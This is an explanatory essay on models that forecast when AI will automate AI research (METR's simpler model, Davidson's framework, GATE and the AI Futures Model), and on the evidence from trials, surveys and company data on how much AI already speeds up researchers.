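Suppose AI had automated a third of AI R&D in January 2026, which is within METR's assumed range of 25% to 50%. The ratio of automated to unautomated work would then be 1 to 2. At 99% automation it would be 99 to 1, which is 198 times higher, so effective compute would have to grow by a factor of $198^{1/v}$. METR assumes that $1/v$ is between 1.5 and 4.2. If it is 2.8, the factor is about 2.7 million.

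METR assumes that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. At a constant 13-fold a year, growth by a factor of 2.7 million takes 5.8 years and ends in the autumn of 2031. But the pace doesn't stay constant. METR has the growth of computing power and of the research workforce slow down after 2029, and software gets harder to improve, while automation pushes the other way. With values near the middle of METR's ranges for the other parameters, the equations give 99% automation in early 2033. METR's own median, from simulations that draw each parameter at random from its range, is 2032. (The introduction to the note puts it late in the year and a later passage in the middle.)

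The date depends heavily on $v$. If $1/v$ is 2, effective compute has to grow about 39,000-fold, which takes just over four years at the starting pace. If $1/v$ is 4, it has to grow 1.5 billion-fold, which takes just over eight years. METR finds that $v$ and $\beta$ affect the date most and that the other parameters have modest effects. Estimating $v$ requires knowing how much more of the work AI takes over as its capabilities improve, and in February 2026 there was little data on this. METR describes the parameter values as educated guesses.

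Kwa concludes that, unless AI progress stalls or is deliberately slowed, every sensible model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036. This seems too strong, because the S-curve assumes that growth in effective compute will automate the last few per cent of tasks as steadily as the middle ones, and nobody can check that yet. Kwa thinks a test on data from before 2026 probably isn't feasible either, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

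A company at 99% automation in this model still needs its researchers. Because no task can substitute for another, research output falls to zero if $L$ is zero, however close $f$ is to 1. Taken literally, the model implies that a company at 99% would not even meet Cotra's standard of "adequacy", which requires that AI could keep some output going after every person stopped work. In practice, AI would presumably attempt the remaining 1% and do it badly, but the model leaves this possibility out.

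### Four models and where they stop

Other models are broader in scope. An early one, published by Tom Davidson in 2023 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, covers all cognitive tasks in the economy. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also simulates the economy that pays for AI development. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is limited to the leading AI company but continues past automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

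| Model | End point | Result | Left out | What moves the date most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's framework, Open Philanthropy, 2023 | AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks | Median 2043 | Training data, delays in deployment, sudden jumps in capability | Training compute needed for full automation |
| *GATE*, 2025 | Automation of all labour tasks | A path for each choice of settings | Training data, new kinds of task, the difference between manual and cognitive work | Effective compute needed for full automation |
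| AI Futures Model, AI Futures Project, since December 2025 | Superintelligence, by way of Automated Coder (AC) and Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Medians for AC between late 2027 and early 2030, as of August 2026 | Feedback from the wider economy | For AC, whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially |
| Simpler model, METR, February 2026 | 99% of AI R&D tasks | Median 2032 | Research taste, the wider economy, complete automation | $v$ and $\beta$ |

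(The entries in the last column for Davidson's framework and *GATE* follow from how the models work. In both, the compute requirement fixes how far AI has to go.)

Davidson treats the forecast as a distance to cover at some speed. The distance is the extra effective compute needed to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that can do all of them. The speed is the growth of effective compute in the largest training run, which is a product of three things:

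$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software} \times \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{dollar}} \times \text{dollars}$$

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, so the middle term measures hardware quality. Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add.

His best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, AI able to do every cognitive task would take $10^{36}$ FLOP to train, and AI able to do a fifth of them would take $10^{32}$. The distance between the two is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude. At half an order of magnitude a year, developers would cover it in eight years without help from AI.

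Davidson acknowledged that the evidence for this distance is weak. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might be enough, which suggests about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and IQ suggest about two, but they don't account for the chance that AI is much better at some tasks than at others. He considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible, which would take two to sixteen years at half an order of magnitude a year.

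Some of his inputs now look dated. He assumed that software for training such AI doubled in efficiency every 2.5 years. He called this conservative and thought a more aggressive figure would bring full automation two to five years closer. METR's assumption of fivefold growth a year implies a doubling about every five months.

Davidson's framework also accounts for a small part of the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for. In the framework, AI can "readily" automate a task only if doing so would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's account of the results, forecasts actual deployment separately. He expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, but about ten years to go from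 being used in 20% of the economy's tasks to being used in more than 95%.

#### Investment in *GATE*

In *GATE*, investment buys chips and research, which raise effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do more kinds of tasks and lets more copies of it work on each one. This raises output, so the economy can invest more in AI. Adjustment costs limit how fast the economy can build chip factories and other capital.

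The model chooses investment as a benevolent planner would, to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. By default, it assumes perfect foresight. Real investors don't know how much computing power full automation requires, and they don't capture all the benefits of research. Epoch AI expects both problems to reduce investment, so the basic version probably gives earlier dates than a version with ordinary investors would. Users can add either problem to a simulation.

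*GATE* is the only one of the four that covers labour in general, so its end point looks closest to full automation of labour. But it does not distinguish between manual and cognitive tasks when modelling how hard they are to automate. Each task, whether wiring a house or writing a contract, becomes possible at some level of effective compute. Anyone who expects robots to lag behind software has to raise the compute requirement, and *GATE* includes no method for working out by how much.

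#### Coding and research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, partly because it separates writing the code for an experiment from knowing which experiment to run. The second skill is research taste. In simplified form, its equations for software progress are

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = T\,X\,S^{1-\beta}, \qquad X = \left(a\,K^{\rho} + (1-a)\,N^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $T$ is the research taste of the company's staff and AI systems, and $X$ is how much experimental work the company gets through. $K$ is computing power for experiments and $N$ is coding labour, both after diminishing returns. The weight $a$ is between 0 and 1, and $\rho$ sets how easily computing power and coding labour can replace each other. As before, $S$ is software efficiency and $\beta$ is how quickly improvements get harder to find.

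The project's median for $\rho$ is slightly below zero, so even an unlimited supply of coders could raise experimental work only up to a limit. Returns to coders also diminish steeply, with four times as many counting as only twice as many. The simpler model sets no such limit on how much labour or computing power can contribute. Kwa argues that this matters little over the period he covers, because the ratio of labour to computing power changes by a factor of only 10 to 100.

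AI's research taste starts to matter once it exceeds that of some human researchers. The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of a median one, and that AI taste continues to improve as effective compute grows. Average taste rises slowly while AI replaces the weaker researchers, then faster as everybody comes to rely on the AI's judgement. Better taste speeds up software progress, which improves taste further. If taste doubles more than $\beta$ times for each doubling of effective compute, this loop accelerates even if the company gets no more computing power. The chance of this was 38% with Eli Lifland's parameters for the first version.

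Equations of this kind can produce extremely fast growth on paper, but Ord argues that they tend to leave out how long each round of the loop takes. Progress can't approach infinity in a finite time unless the time per round shrinks towards zero. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its model so that a company has to train a new AI before it benefits from better software. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, report that this makes very fast takeoffs less likely. This change affects the time from AC to superintelligence more than the date of AC, which depends mainly on where the model puts the threshold.

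### Using time horizons to set the threshold

The AI Futures Model originally used METR's time horizons to set the threshold for AC. To measure a time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI model. It fits a curve to the AI model's success rate against task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

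In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, a little above its earlier figure for that model. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since the series began in 2019, and every 89 days since 2024.

To get a threshold from this series, the AI Futures Project estimates how the time horizon has grown with effective compute, extends that trend to the horizon it thinks an AC would need, and uses the effective compute at that point as the threshold. METR's measurements don't settle which horizon an AC needs or what shape the trend has, so the project has to judge both.

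The project's median estimate of the time horizon needed for AC is about 125 years. That is less absurd than it sounds, since 125 engineers working on a program for a year put in 125 years of labour. But METR has no tasks like this, and someone could reasonably argue that AI able to do a one-year task on its own could already replace the engineers.

The simple extrapolation in the table shows how much depends on the choice. It starts from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, counts 2,000 working hours to a year, and keeps the doubling time constant.

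| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 89 days | Date if doubling takes 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.6 | End of 2027 | Mid-2030 |
| 125 years | 15.5 | Autumn 2029 | Spring 2034 |

Making the required horizon 125 times longer delays the date by less than two years at the faster rate and by less than four at the slower one. The shape of the trend can matter more. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 89 days, the horizon reaches 125 years in about two years instead of nearly four. It also becomes infinite after 890 days, because the doubling times add up to a finite total:

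$$89 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{89}{1 - 0.9} = 890 \text{ days}$$

Time horizons may double faster and faster because long tasks differ less from each other in the skills they require than short ones do. Someone who can manage a one-year project probably has most of the skills for a two-year project, whereas going from a one-minute task to an hour-long one may require learning to plan. An AI that could replace people on any project would also have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. But longer projects may depend on judgement that an AI can only learn slowly because the feedback comes late. The faster doubling since 2024 fits either continued acceleration or a single change of pace followed by steady growth.

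Ord shows that a trend can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. If the second doubling takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, and so on, the total time has no upper limit, so the horizon stays finite at every date. But the date of AC depends on how quickly the doublings shorten before the threshold, whether or not they would eventually lead to infinity.

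METR points out that the parameter for this shape can move the AI Futures Model's date for AC from 2028 to 2049, and considers time horizons too poorly defined to estimate the parameter well. Because this one disputed number can shift the model's main result by 21 years, the model provides little information about the date, however careful the rest of it is.

More measurements would help, but METR lacks tasks long enough to make them. In May 2026 it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, the task length at which it would fail half the time depends on a few of the longest tasks or exceeds them all. Writing longer tasks is slow because someone has to establish how long each takes a skilled person, which for a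 task of several weeks means weeks of expensive work.

Errors in the level of the time horizon change the forecast date fairly little. In March 2026 METR corrected its analysis and cut recent values by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% cut delays the date by about a month. If Mythos Preview's true horizon were 64 hours instead of 16, the date would be two doublings, or about six months, earlier. The date depends far more on whether the doubling time is getting shorter, but the evidence for that would come from the same unreliable values.

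Kwa's simpler model therefore doesn't use time horizons. Lifland and colleagues also say that relying on them has "huge weaknesses", including that AC may not correspond to any finite horizon. Their August version can instead set the threshold by coding uplift, which they prefer, or by revenue. They were surprised that all three methods gave similar dates for AC. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same three people chose the inputs for each method, and the methods share the rest of the model.

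### Counting partial automation

AI was already helping with AI research in 2026, well before anyone claimed to have an AC. A model that ignores this help until an AC exists will give a later date than one that counts it from the start.

A toy calculation gives an idea of the size of the difference. Suppose AI's share of research tasks, $x$, rises steadily from 0 to 1 as developers cover the distance to full automation. Suppose also that progress speeds up by a factor of $1/(1-x)^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is again the response of research to labour. As a fraction of the time it would take without AI's help, the journey takes

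$$\int_0^1 (1-x)^{\alpha}\,dx = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ is the weight of labour in research. If research depends only on labour, $\alpha$ is 1 and an eight-year timeline shrinks to four years. If research also depends heavily on computing power, so that $\alpha$ is 0.2, the timeline shrinks only to six years and eight months. Both calculations assume that AI is equally useful at every stage.

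The published models behave similarly. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, getting from 20% to 100% automation takes about 12 years if AI doesn't help and about 5 if it does. The effect is larger than in the toy calculation because AI in his model also speeds up hardware research and raises output, which pays for bigger training runs. His median for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than in Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors, the framework he extended. Open Philanthropy attributes about six years of the difference to AI systems that fall short of full automation.

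The effect in METR's simpler model is much smaller. With the same middle values as before, freezing AI's contribution at its January 2026 level delays 99% automation by only about eight months. Automating 99% of tasks instead of a third multiplies the effective labour on the remaining tasks by 67, but with $\alpha$ at about 0.2, this raises research output only 2.4-fold. Growth in computing power alone raises research output more than a hundredfold by 2035. The two models differ in how much it matters that AI is already doing research, mainly because they differ in how far research can speed up without more computing power.

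The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the models the project had published with *AI 2027*, its scenario of rapid AI progress. The project attributes a significant part of the difference to lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding.

Takeoff is the period between useful AI and full automation. In a model that counts partial automation, a slower takeoff makes full automation arrive earlier if its difficulty is fixed, because useful AI arrives sooner and has more time to help. In Davidson's model, shortening takeoff by two years while keeping the final difficulty the same delays full automation by three years. Somebody who expected AI to be doing almost no research today but sees it doing a fifth should usually move their date earlier, even if the remaining four-fifths look hard.

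Each model uses a measurement of AI's present contribution differently. In Davidson's framework, that contribution raises the amount of software and hardware research done each year. In *GATE*, partial automation raises output, which increases both the money available to invest in AI and the incentive to invest it. In METR's simpler model, labour uplift gives the starting value of $f$, the share of tasks automated, because uplift is $1/(1-f)$. An uplift of 1.5x in January 2026 means a third of tasks were automated, and 4x would have meant three-quarters. With the middle parameter values, starting at three-quarters instead of a third moves 99% automation from early 2033 to the first half of 2030.

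In the original AI Futures Model, the same measurement would have changed the date of AC much less. Present coding uplift affected the speed of research before the threshold, but the time-horizon trend set the threshold itself. In the version that uses uplift to set the threshold, uplift affects both the speed and the threshold. A forecaster who reads that a new uplift figure has moved the project's date therefore needs to know which version produced that date.

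Forecasters can also count AI's help twice. If software efficiency grew fivefold last year, some of that growth may be due to AI. A forecaster who takes the fivefold rate as what people would achieve alone and then multiplies it by AI's uplift will get a date that is too early. METR's model avoids this by treating fivefold as the rate with the automation of January 2026 already included, so only later automation speeds it up. For the same reason, a model with no feedback that extends a recent trend still includes some of AI's help. It assumes that AI will keep adding as much to the pace as it does now.

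## Measuring how much AI research AI already does

In METR's simpler model, a higher starting uplift can move the forecast date years earlier. But published estimates of labour uplift for 2025 and 2026 range from 0.84x, meaning AI slowed people down, to about 12x.

Some of this spread is real, because the tools improved quickly and the people in each study do different jobs, but a lot of it comes from differences in method. In a controlled trial, researchers observe people working both with AI and without it. Survey respondents have to imagine the work they would have done without AI, and company records of code or completed tasks don't include this comparison.

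### Trials with and without AI

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. The developers recorded how long the work took, and tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

This result is now history, since it describes the tools of early 2025. In August 2025 METR started a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The table gives the results that METR (2026) published in February, with each change in time converted to an uplift. (If a task takes 18% less time, the uplift is 1/0.82, or 1.22x.)

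| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both intervals from late 2025 include zero, so on these numbers alone AI might have made no difference. METR thinks the estimates probably understate how much AI helps, because the people and tasks that gain most from it tended to stay out of the trial. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too.

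One developer in METR's trial admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose this developer has eight tasks. Seven take four hours each without AI and 5% less time with it, and the eighth takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. All eight take 48 hours without AI and 28.6 with it, an uplift of about 1.7x. If the developer keeps the eighth task out of the trial, METR measures an uplift of 1.05x.

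Other problems probably also make AI's speedup look smaller than it is. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if METR had banned AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the tasks that go badly without AI, work without AI looks faster than it is. Developers who run several agents at once also find it hard to say how long each task took. If they count the time an agent spent running while they did something else, work with AI looks slower than it is.

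The late-2025 figures are therefore best treated as a noisy lower bound on uplift for open-source developers at that time. Researchers at a leading AI company in late 2026 have much better models and a much larger budget for running them, so their uplift could be far higher.

Better trials are possible, but each design has a drawback. METR could assign each person to work either with or without AI throughout, which would stop participants from holding back particular tasks. But the keenest AI users would then be even less willing to join, and the estimate would be less precise. METR could also give everyone the same fixed tasks, but then the result would depend on which tasks it picked. Any trial also gets more expensive as AI improves, because somebody has to do the work without it.

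### Asking people about their own speed-up

A company can cheaply survey its own researchers in a day, but people seem to be bad at judging how AI affects their working time. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated this effect by an average of 40 percentage points. Their tasks took 19% longer with AI, so they must have believed it was saving them about a fifth of their time. METR (2025) considered the overestimate a more robust finding than the slowdown.

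The error arises partly because nobody has a record of the week they would have had without AI, and partly because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher used to spend a 40-hour week on analysis. With AI, the same analysis takes 30 hours, and she spends the other ten building five dashboards, which take two hours each but would have taken 20 hours each without AI. If asked how long this week's work would have taken without AI, she would be correct to say 140 hours, a speed-up of 3.5x. But without AI she would never have spent 100 hours on dashboards. If each dashboard is worth as much to her project as four hours of the old analysis, her week now produces the value of 60 hours of that analysis instead of 40, or only 1.5x as much.

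Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and tried to separate AI's effect on the speed of their work from its effect on the value. METR reports a median speed-up of 3x but a median increase in value of only 1.4x to 2x, depending on how the value question was worded. In one version, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI. In another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would need to replace them. Value is more relevant for forecasting, because an AI company's progress depends on useful research, and extra output such as dashboards may not add much.

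Even the value figures are probably too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was somewhat suspicious of two more and could not judge another two. The last seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that this had raised the quantity of output more than its value. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 40-point error, though they might also be overcorrecting. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and heavier users of AI reported larger gains.

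The respondents' memories also seem to conflict with METR's first trial. They recalled a 1.3x uplift in value for March 2025, when AI was slowing down the developers in the trial. The two groups were different people doing different work, so both figures could be right, but the discrepancy is some reason to doubt the respondents' memories.

Anthropic's staff survey gave a geometric mean of 4x. A geometric mean is the $n$th root of the product of $n$ answers, and a few huge answers affect it less than they affect an ordinary mean. For example, the answers 1x, 4x and 16x have an ordinary mean of 7x but a geometric mean of 4x. The geometric mean would still be too high if nearly everybody overestimated.

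METR guesses that Anthropic's staff report a gain in speed, by estimating how long their present tasks would take without AI. In METR's own survey, the estimated gain in speed was 1.5 to 2.1 times the estimated gains in value. If the same ratio holds at Anthropic, a 4x gain in speed is a gain of about 1.9x to 2.7x in value. Small samples have also been a problem. The surveys in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the documents Anthropic published about those models, had fewer than 20 respondents each. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic polled 130 people on Slack. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR also criticised how the survey questions were framed and how coarse the answer options were, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

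Informal polls in October 2026 gave an uplift of about 12x. Better models may explain part of the rise from 4x, but the polls provide no way to separate that from differences in who answered and how they understood the question. They are the weakest evidence for any of the uplift figures, so 12x would need a large discount before being used in a timeline model.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months, according to its November report *Research acceleration* (2026). The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The survey had 101 respondents, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

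If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 people without them, each person's uplift is 100/60, or about 1.7x. This could be too low, since people who lost frontier agents might still have older ones, and a team that loses 40% of its members also loses what they know. It could also be too high, because people answering a hypothetical question don't have to give anything up. METR's respondents said they would give up a median of 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, which METR considers weak evidence. Still, OpenAI's researchers are evidently far from preferring AI to all their colleagues, which is roughly what an Automated Coder would require for software engineers.

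On this evidence, an uplift of around 2x at the leading companies in the spring of 2026 seems more likely than 4x. An uplift of 2x is at the top of the range METR assumes for January in its simpler model. It is hard to say how much higher the figure was by the autumn.

### Counting code, experiments and agent hours

Companies can count work without relying on anyone's memory or imagination, but the counts are hard to interpret. The best-known count is the share of code that AI writes. At Anthropic, AI wrote over 80% of merged code in May 2026. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites 50% of new code at Google.

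Anthropic's 80% covers only writing code, while $f$ in the formula $1/(1-f)$ covers all AI R&D tasks. Using 80% as $f$ would therefore overstate the uplift, at 5x. If researchers spend 40% of their time writing code, and AI does 80% of that without taking up any human time, AI has taken over 32% of their work. The uplift is then 1/0.68, or about 1.5x. Even this is too high, because somebody usually has to specify and review the code.

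Counts of experiments have a similar weakness. In the first of its two reports titled *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI found that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown a lot, so its researchers would probably have run more experiments anyway.

The September report also said that in mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, whether or not it achieves anything. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents and doesn't show how many researchers they could replace.

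By October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) notes that this is per calendar day, which is about eight per working day if researchers work five days a week. At the list prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, up 62% in a month. Researchers evidently find the agents worth using. But OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, and an agent that needs ten attempts costs more than one that needs only one.

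Anthropic's R&D Automation Index grades the company's AI research work, including work other than coding, by how much of it Claude does. At the level Anthropic calls AL4, Claude "leads" the work under human supervision. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI R&D at this level had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

A timeline model can't use the 26% directly as $f$. The figure could be too low, because Claude may contribute a lot to work it doesn't lead, or too high, because people still supervise the work it does lead. A threshold can also exaggerate a trend. Suppose Claude does 60% of the work on every project in February and 75% in August, and Anthropic counts Claude as leading a project once it does 70% of the work. The index would rise from 0% to 100% in six months, although Claude's contribution had risen by only a quarter.

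Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. This makes it practical to grade a large amount of work, but a model could easily overrate work that looks finished, especially if a similar model produced it. Outside researchers could check for this by grading a random sample of the same projects without seeing the model's ratings.

### How agents do on real research tasks

AI models already do very well on some tests of AI research skills. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark describes a test in which Anthropic's models have to make a small training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from 2.9x with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 52x with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A human researcher is expected to need four to eight hours to reach 4x. These figures measure how much faster the program runs, not labour uplift. The task also suits AI unusually well, because the running time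 shows immediately whether a change has worked. Clark concedes that every benchmark has flaws and bases his case on the overall trend.

OpenAI's data on the tasks its researchers give to agents are more informative. An AI classifier labeled each task in the September data as a success or failure, leaving out those with an uncertain outcome, and estimated how long the task would have taken a person. In its November report, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

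Success rates varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and OpenAI warned that changes in their choices may explain part of the improvement. If researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of those tasks, success rates could rise even if the models stay the same. If they delegate harder tasks as the models improve, the rates would understate the improvement.

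In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam used these data to argue, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, that benchmarks and influential forecasts badly overstate what AI can do. By his calculation, agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests and for faulty tools. The Google figure comes from a single chart Google released with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave task lengths 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure.

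OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Suppose the success rate $p$ depends on task length $h$ in the usual way for time horizons:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,\log_2 h$$

There are two success rates for each month, which is just enough to solve for $a$ and $b$. Treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
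|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |

The 80% horizon for October matches Naam's, even without his adjustment, and has hardly grown, which supports his claim that progress on real work at this level of reliability is slow. But the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months. It doubled about every five months, which is between the 89 and 196 days that METR found on its benchmark. These estimates are crude because each curve has only two points, and the 80% figures are especially uncertain because they are well below the two-hour tasks from which the calculation starts. Still, Naam's conclusion about growth seems to depend heavily on the success rate he chose.

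Which success rate matters depends on how easily people can check the results and how much damage a mistake could do. An agent that fails half the time is still very useful if a researcher can tell at a glance whether its code works, but even an 80% success rate is too low if a mistake could ruin a training run that costs millions of dollars.

The difference in level between real work and benchmarks is harder to dismiss. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's tasks at four hours, 15 times as long as the October figure for OpenAI. Benchmark tasks are easier than real work in several ways. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists some that METR itself acknowledges, such as automatic scoring, no need to work with other agents, and few limits on resources. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) adds that in a real workplace it may be unclear what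 needs doing, and people may disagree about whether it was done well.

But part of the difference comes from how task length is measured. METR times skilled people who may not know the particular project, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code well, 16 minutes at OpenAI could correspond to nearly three hours on METR's scale. Researchers may also step in to correct an agent that would have finished without them, and the agent then isn't counted as succeeding "on its own". These effects could explain most of a 15-fold difference. Tasks longer than Naam's 16 minutes can still be worth giving to an agent.

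#### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set itself the previous autumn. It defined this as AI that "can carry out well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the same report, OpenAI said that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI may well have met its definition, but the definition doesn't include a success rate. "Can carry out" could mean nine times in ten or only occasionally with help, so the claim is of little use to a forecaster.

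The definition also leaves out deciding what to research, where AI still seems weakest. According to Infobae, the researchers who handled initial training credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

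AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an independent experiment that found a similar weakness. A team led from Princeton gave agents the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars for computing and AI use, and six days. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but abandoned them after tests on poor or synthetic data, and they stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. The experiment covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Even so, it tested research judgement, which the counts of code and agent hours cannot measure.

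### What a better set of measurements would contain

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI R&D automation and its effects, including effects on people's ability to oversee the research. Several would fill gaps in the current evidence.

The most useful measurement for forecasting would be an experiment that gave the same AI research tasks to people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. This would be about as close as anyone could get to Cotra's test of removing the humans without actually removing them. Automatically tracking how researchers spend their time would show how much of their job is writing code, which is needed to interpret Anthropic's 80%. Companies could also record how often AI-written code and analyses turn out to have defects under different amounts of human review, since a rise in output means less if errors rise too.

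Chan and colleagues consider some financial and staffing figures relatively easy to collect, including the number of researchers, the share of computing power that goes to each activity, and the share of research spending that goes to computing instead of people. If AI were replacing researchers, a company would probably spend more on running its own models and less on salaries. But spending on computing also rises when a company trains a bigger model, so Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together.

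Companies may not want to publish all this. Naam praises the detail OpenAI has released but complains that Anthropic has released much less. Naam also objects that Anthropic had METR redact the most compelling evidence from METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect sensitive figures in confidence and publish industry-wide totals.

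The table lists the main measurements so far. The last column gives the likely error from reading each figure as labour uplift or as the share of AI research that AI does.

| Measure | Value | Date | Who measured it | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with 16 experienced developers | 0.84x | February–June 2025 | METR | Too low for current tools |
| Trial with returning and new developers | 1.22x and 1.04x | From August 2025 | METR | Too low: keen users and suitable tasks stayed out |
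| Survey of 349 technical workers, value of work | 1.4x–2x | February–April 2026 | METR | Probably too high |
| Same survey, speed of work | 3x | February–April 2026 | METR | Too high: includes tasks not worth doing without AI |
| Staff survey, geometric mean | 4x | 2026 | Anthropic | Too high if staff reported speed |
| Informal polls | About 12x | October 2026 | Informal pollsters | Probably much too high |
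| Headcount that staff would trade for agents | 40%, implying about 1.7x | Reported November 2026 | OpenAI | Unclear: hypothetical choice |
| AI's share of merged code | Over 80% | May 2026 | Anthropic | Too high: coding is only part of research |
| Share of AI R&D that Claude "leads" | 26% | August 2026 | Anthropic, using its own models | Unclear: omits lesser help, ignores supervision |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 | Mid-August 2026 | OpenAI | Too high: counts running time, not results |
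| Tasks of 2–4 hours that agents complete alone | 46% | October 2026 | OpenAI | Unclear: researchers choose the tasks |
| 80% time horizon on real tasks | 16 minutes at OpenAI, 9 at Google | Autumn 2026 | Naam, from company data | Too low if compared directly with METR's benchmark |

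## From faster research work to faster AI progress

If AI let every researcher at a company work four times as fast, AI progress would speed up by much less than four times, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments and bigger training runs. Under the assumptions used below, this 4x labour uplift would make progress about 1.5 times as fast. A 4x uplift is also hard to reach, because AI has to speed up most of what researchers do.

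### Work that AI doesn't speed up

Suppose AI speeds up a share $f$ of researchers' work by a factor of $s$ and doesn't help with the rest. Work that used to take an hour now takes $1-f$ of an hour for the part AI doesn't help with and $f/s$ for the part it does. The labour uplift is therefore

$$U = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

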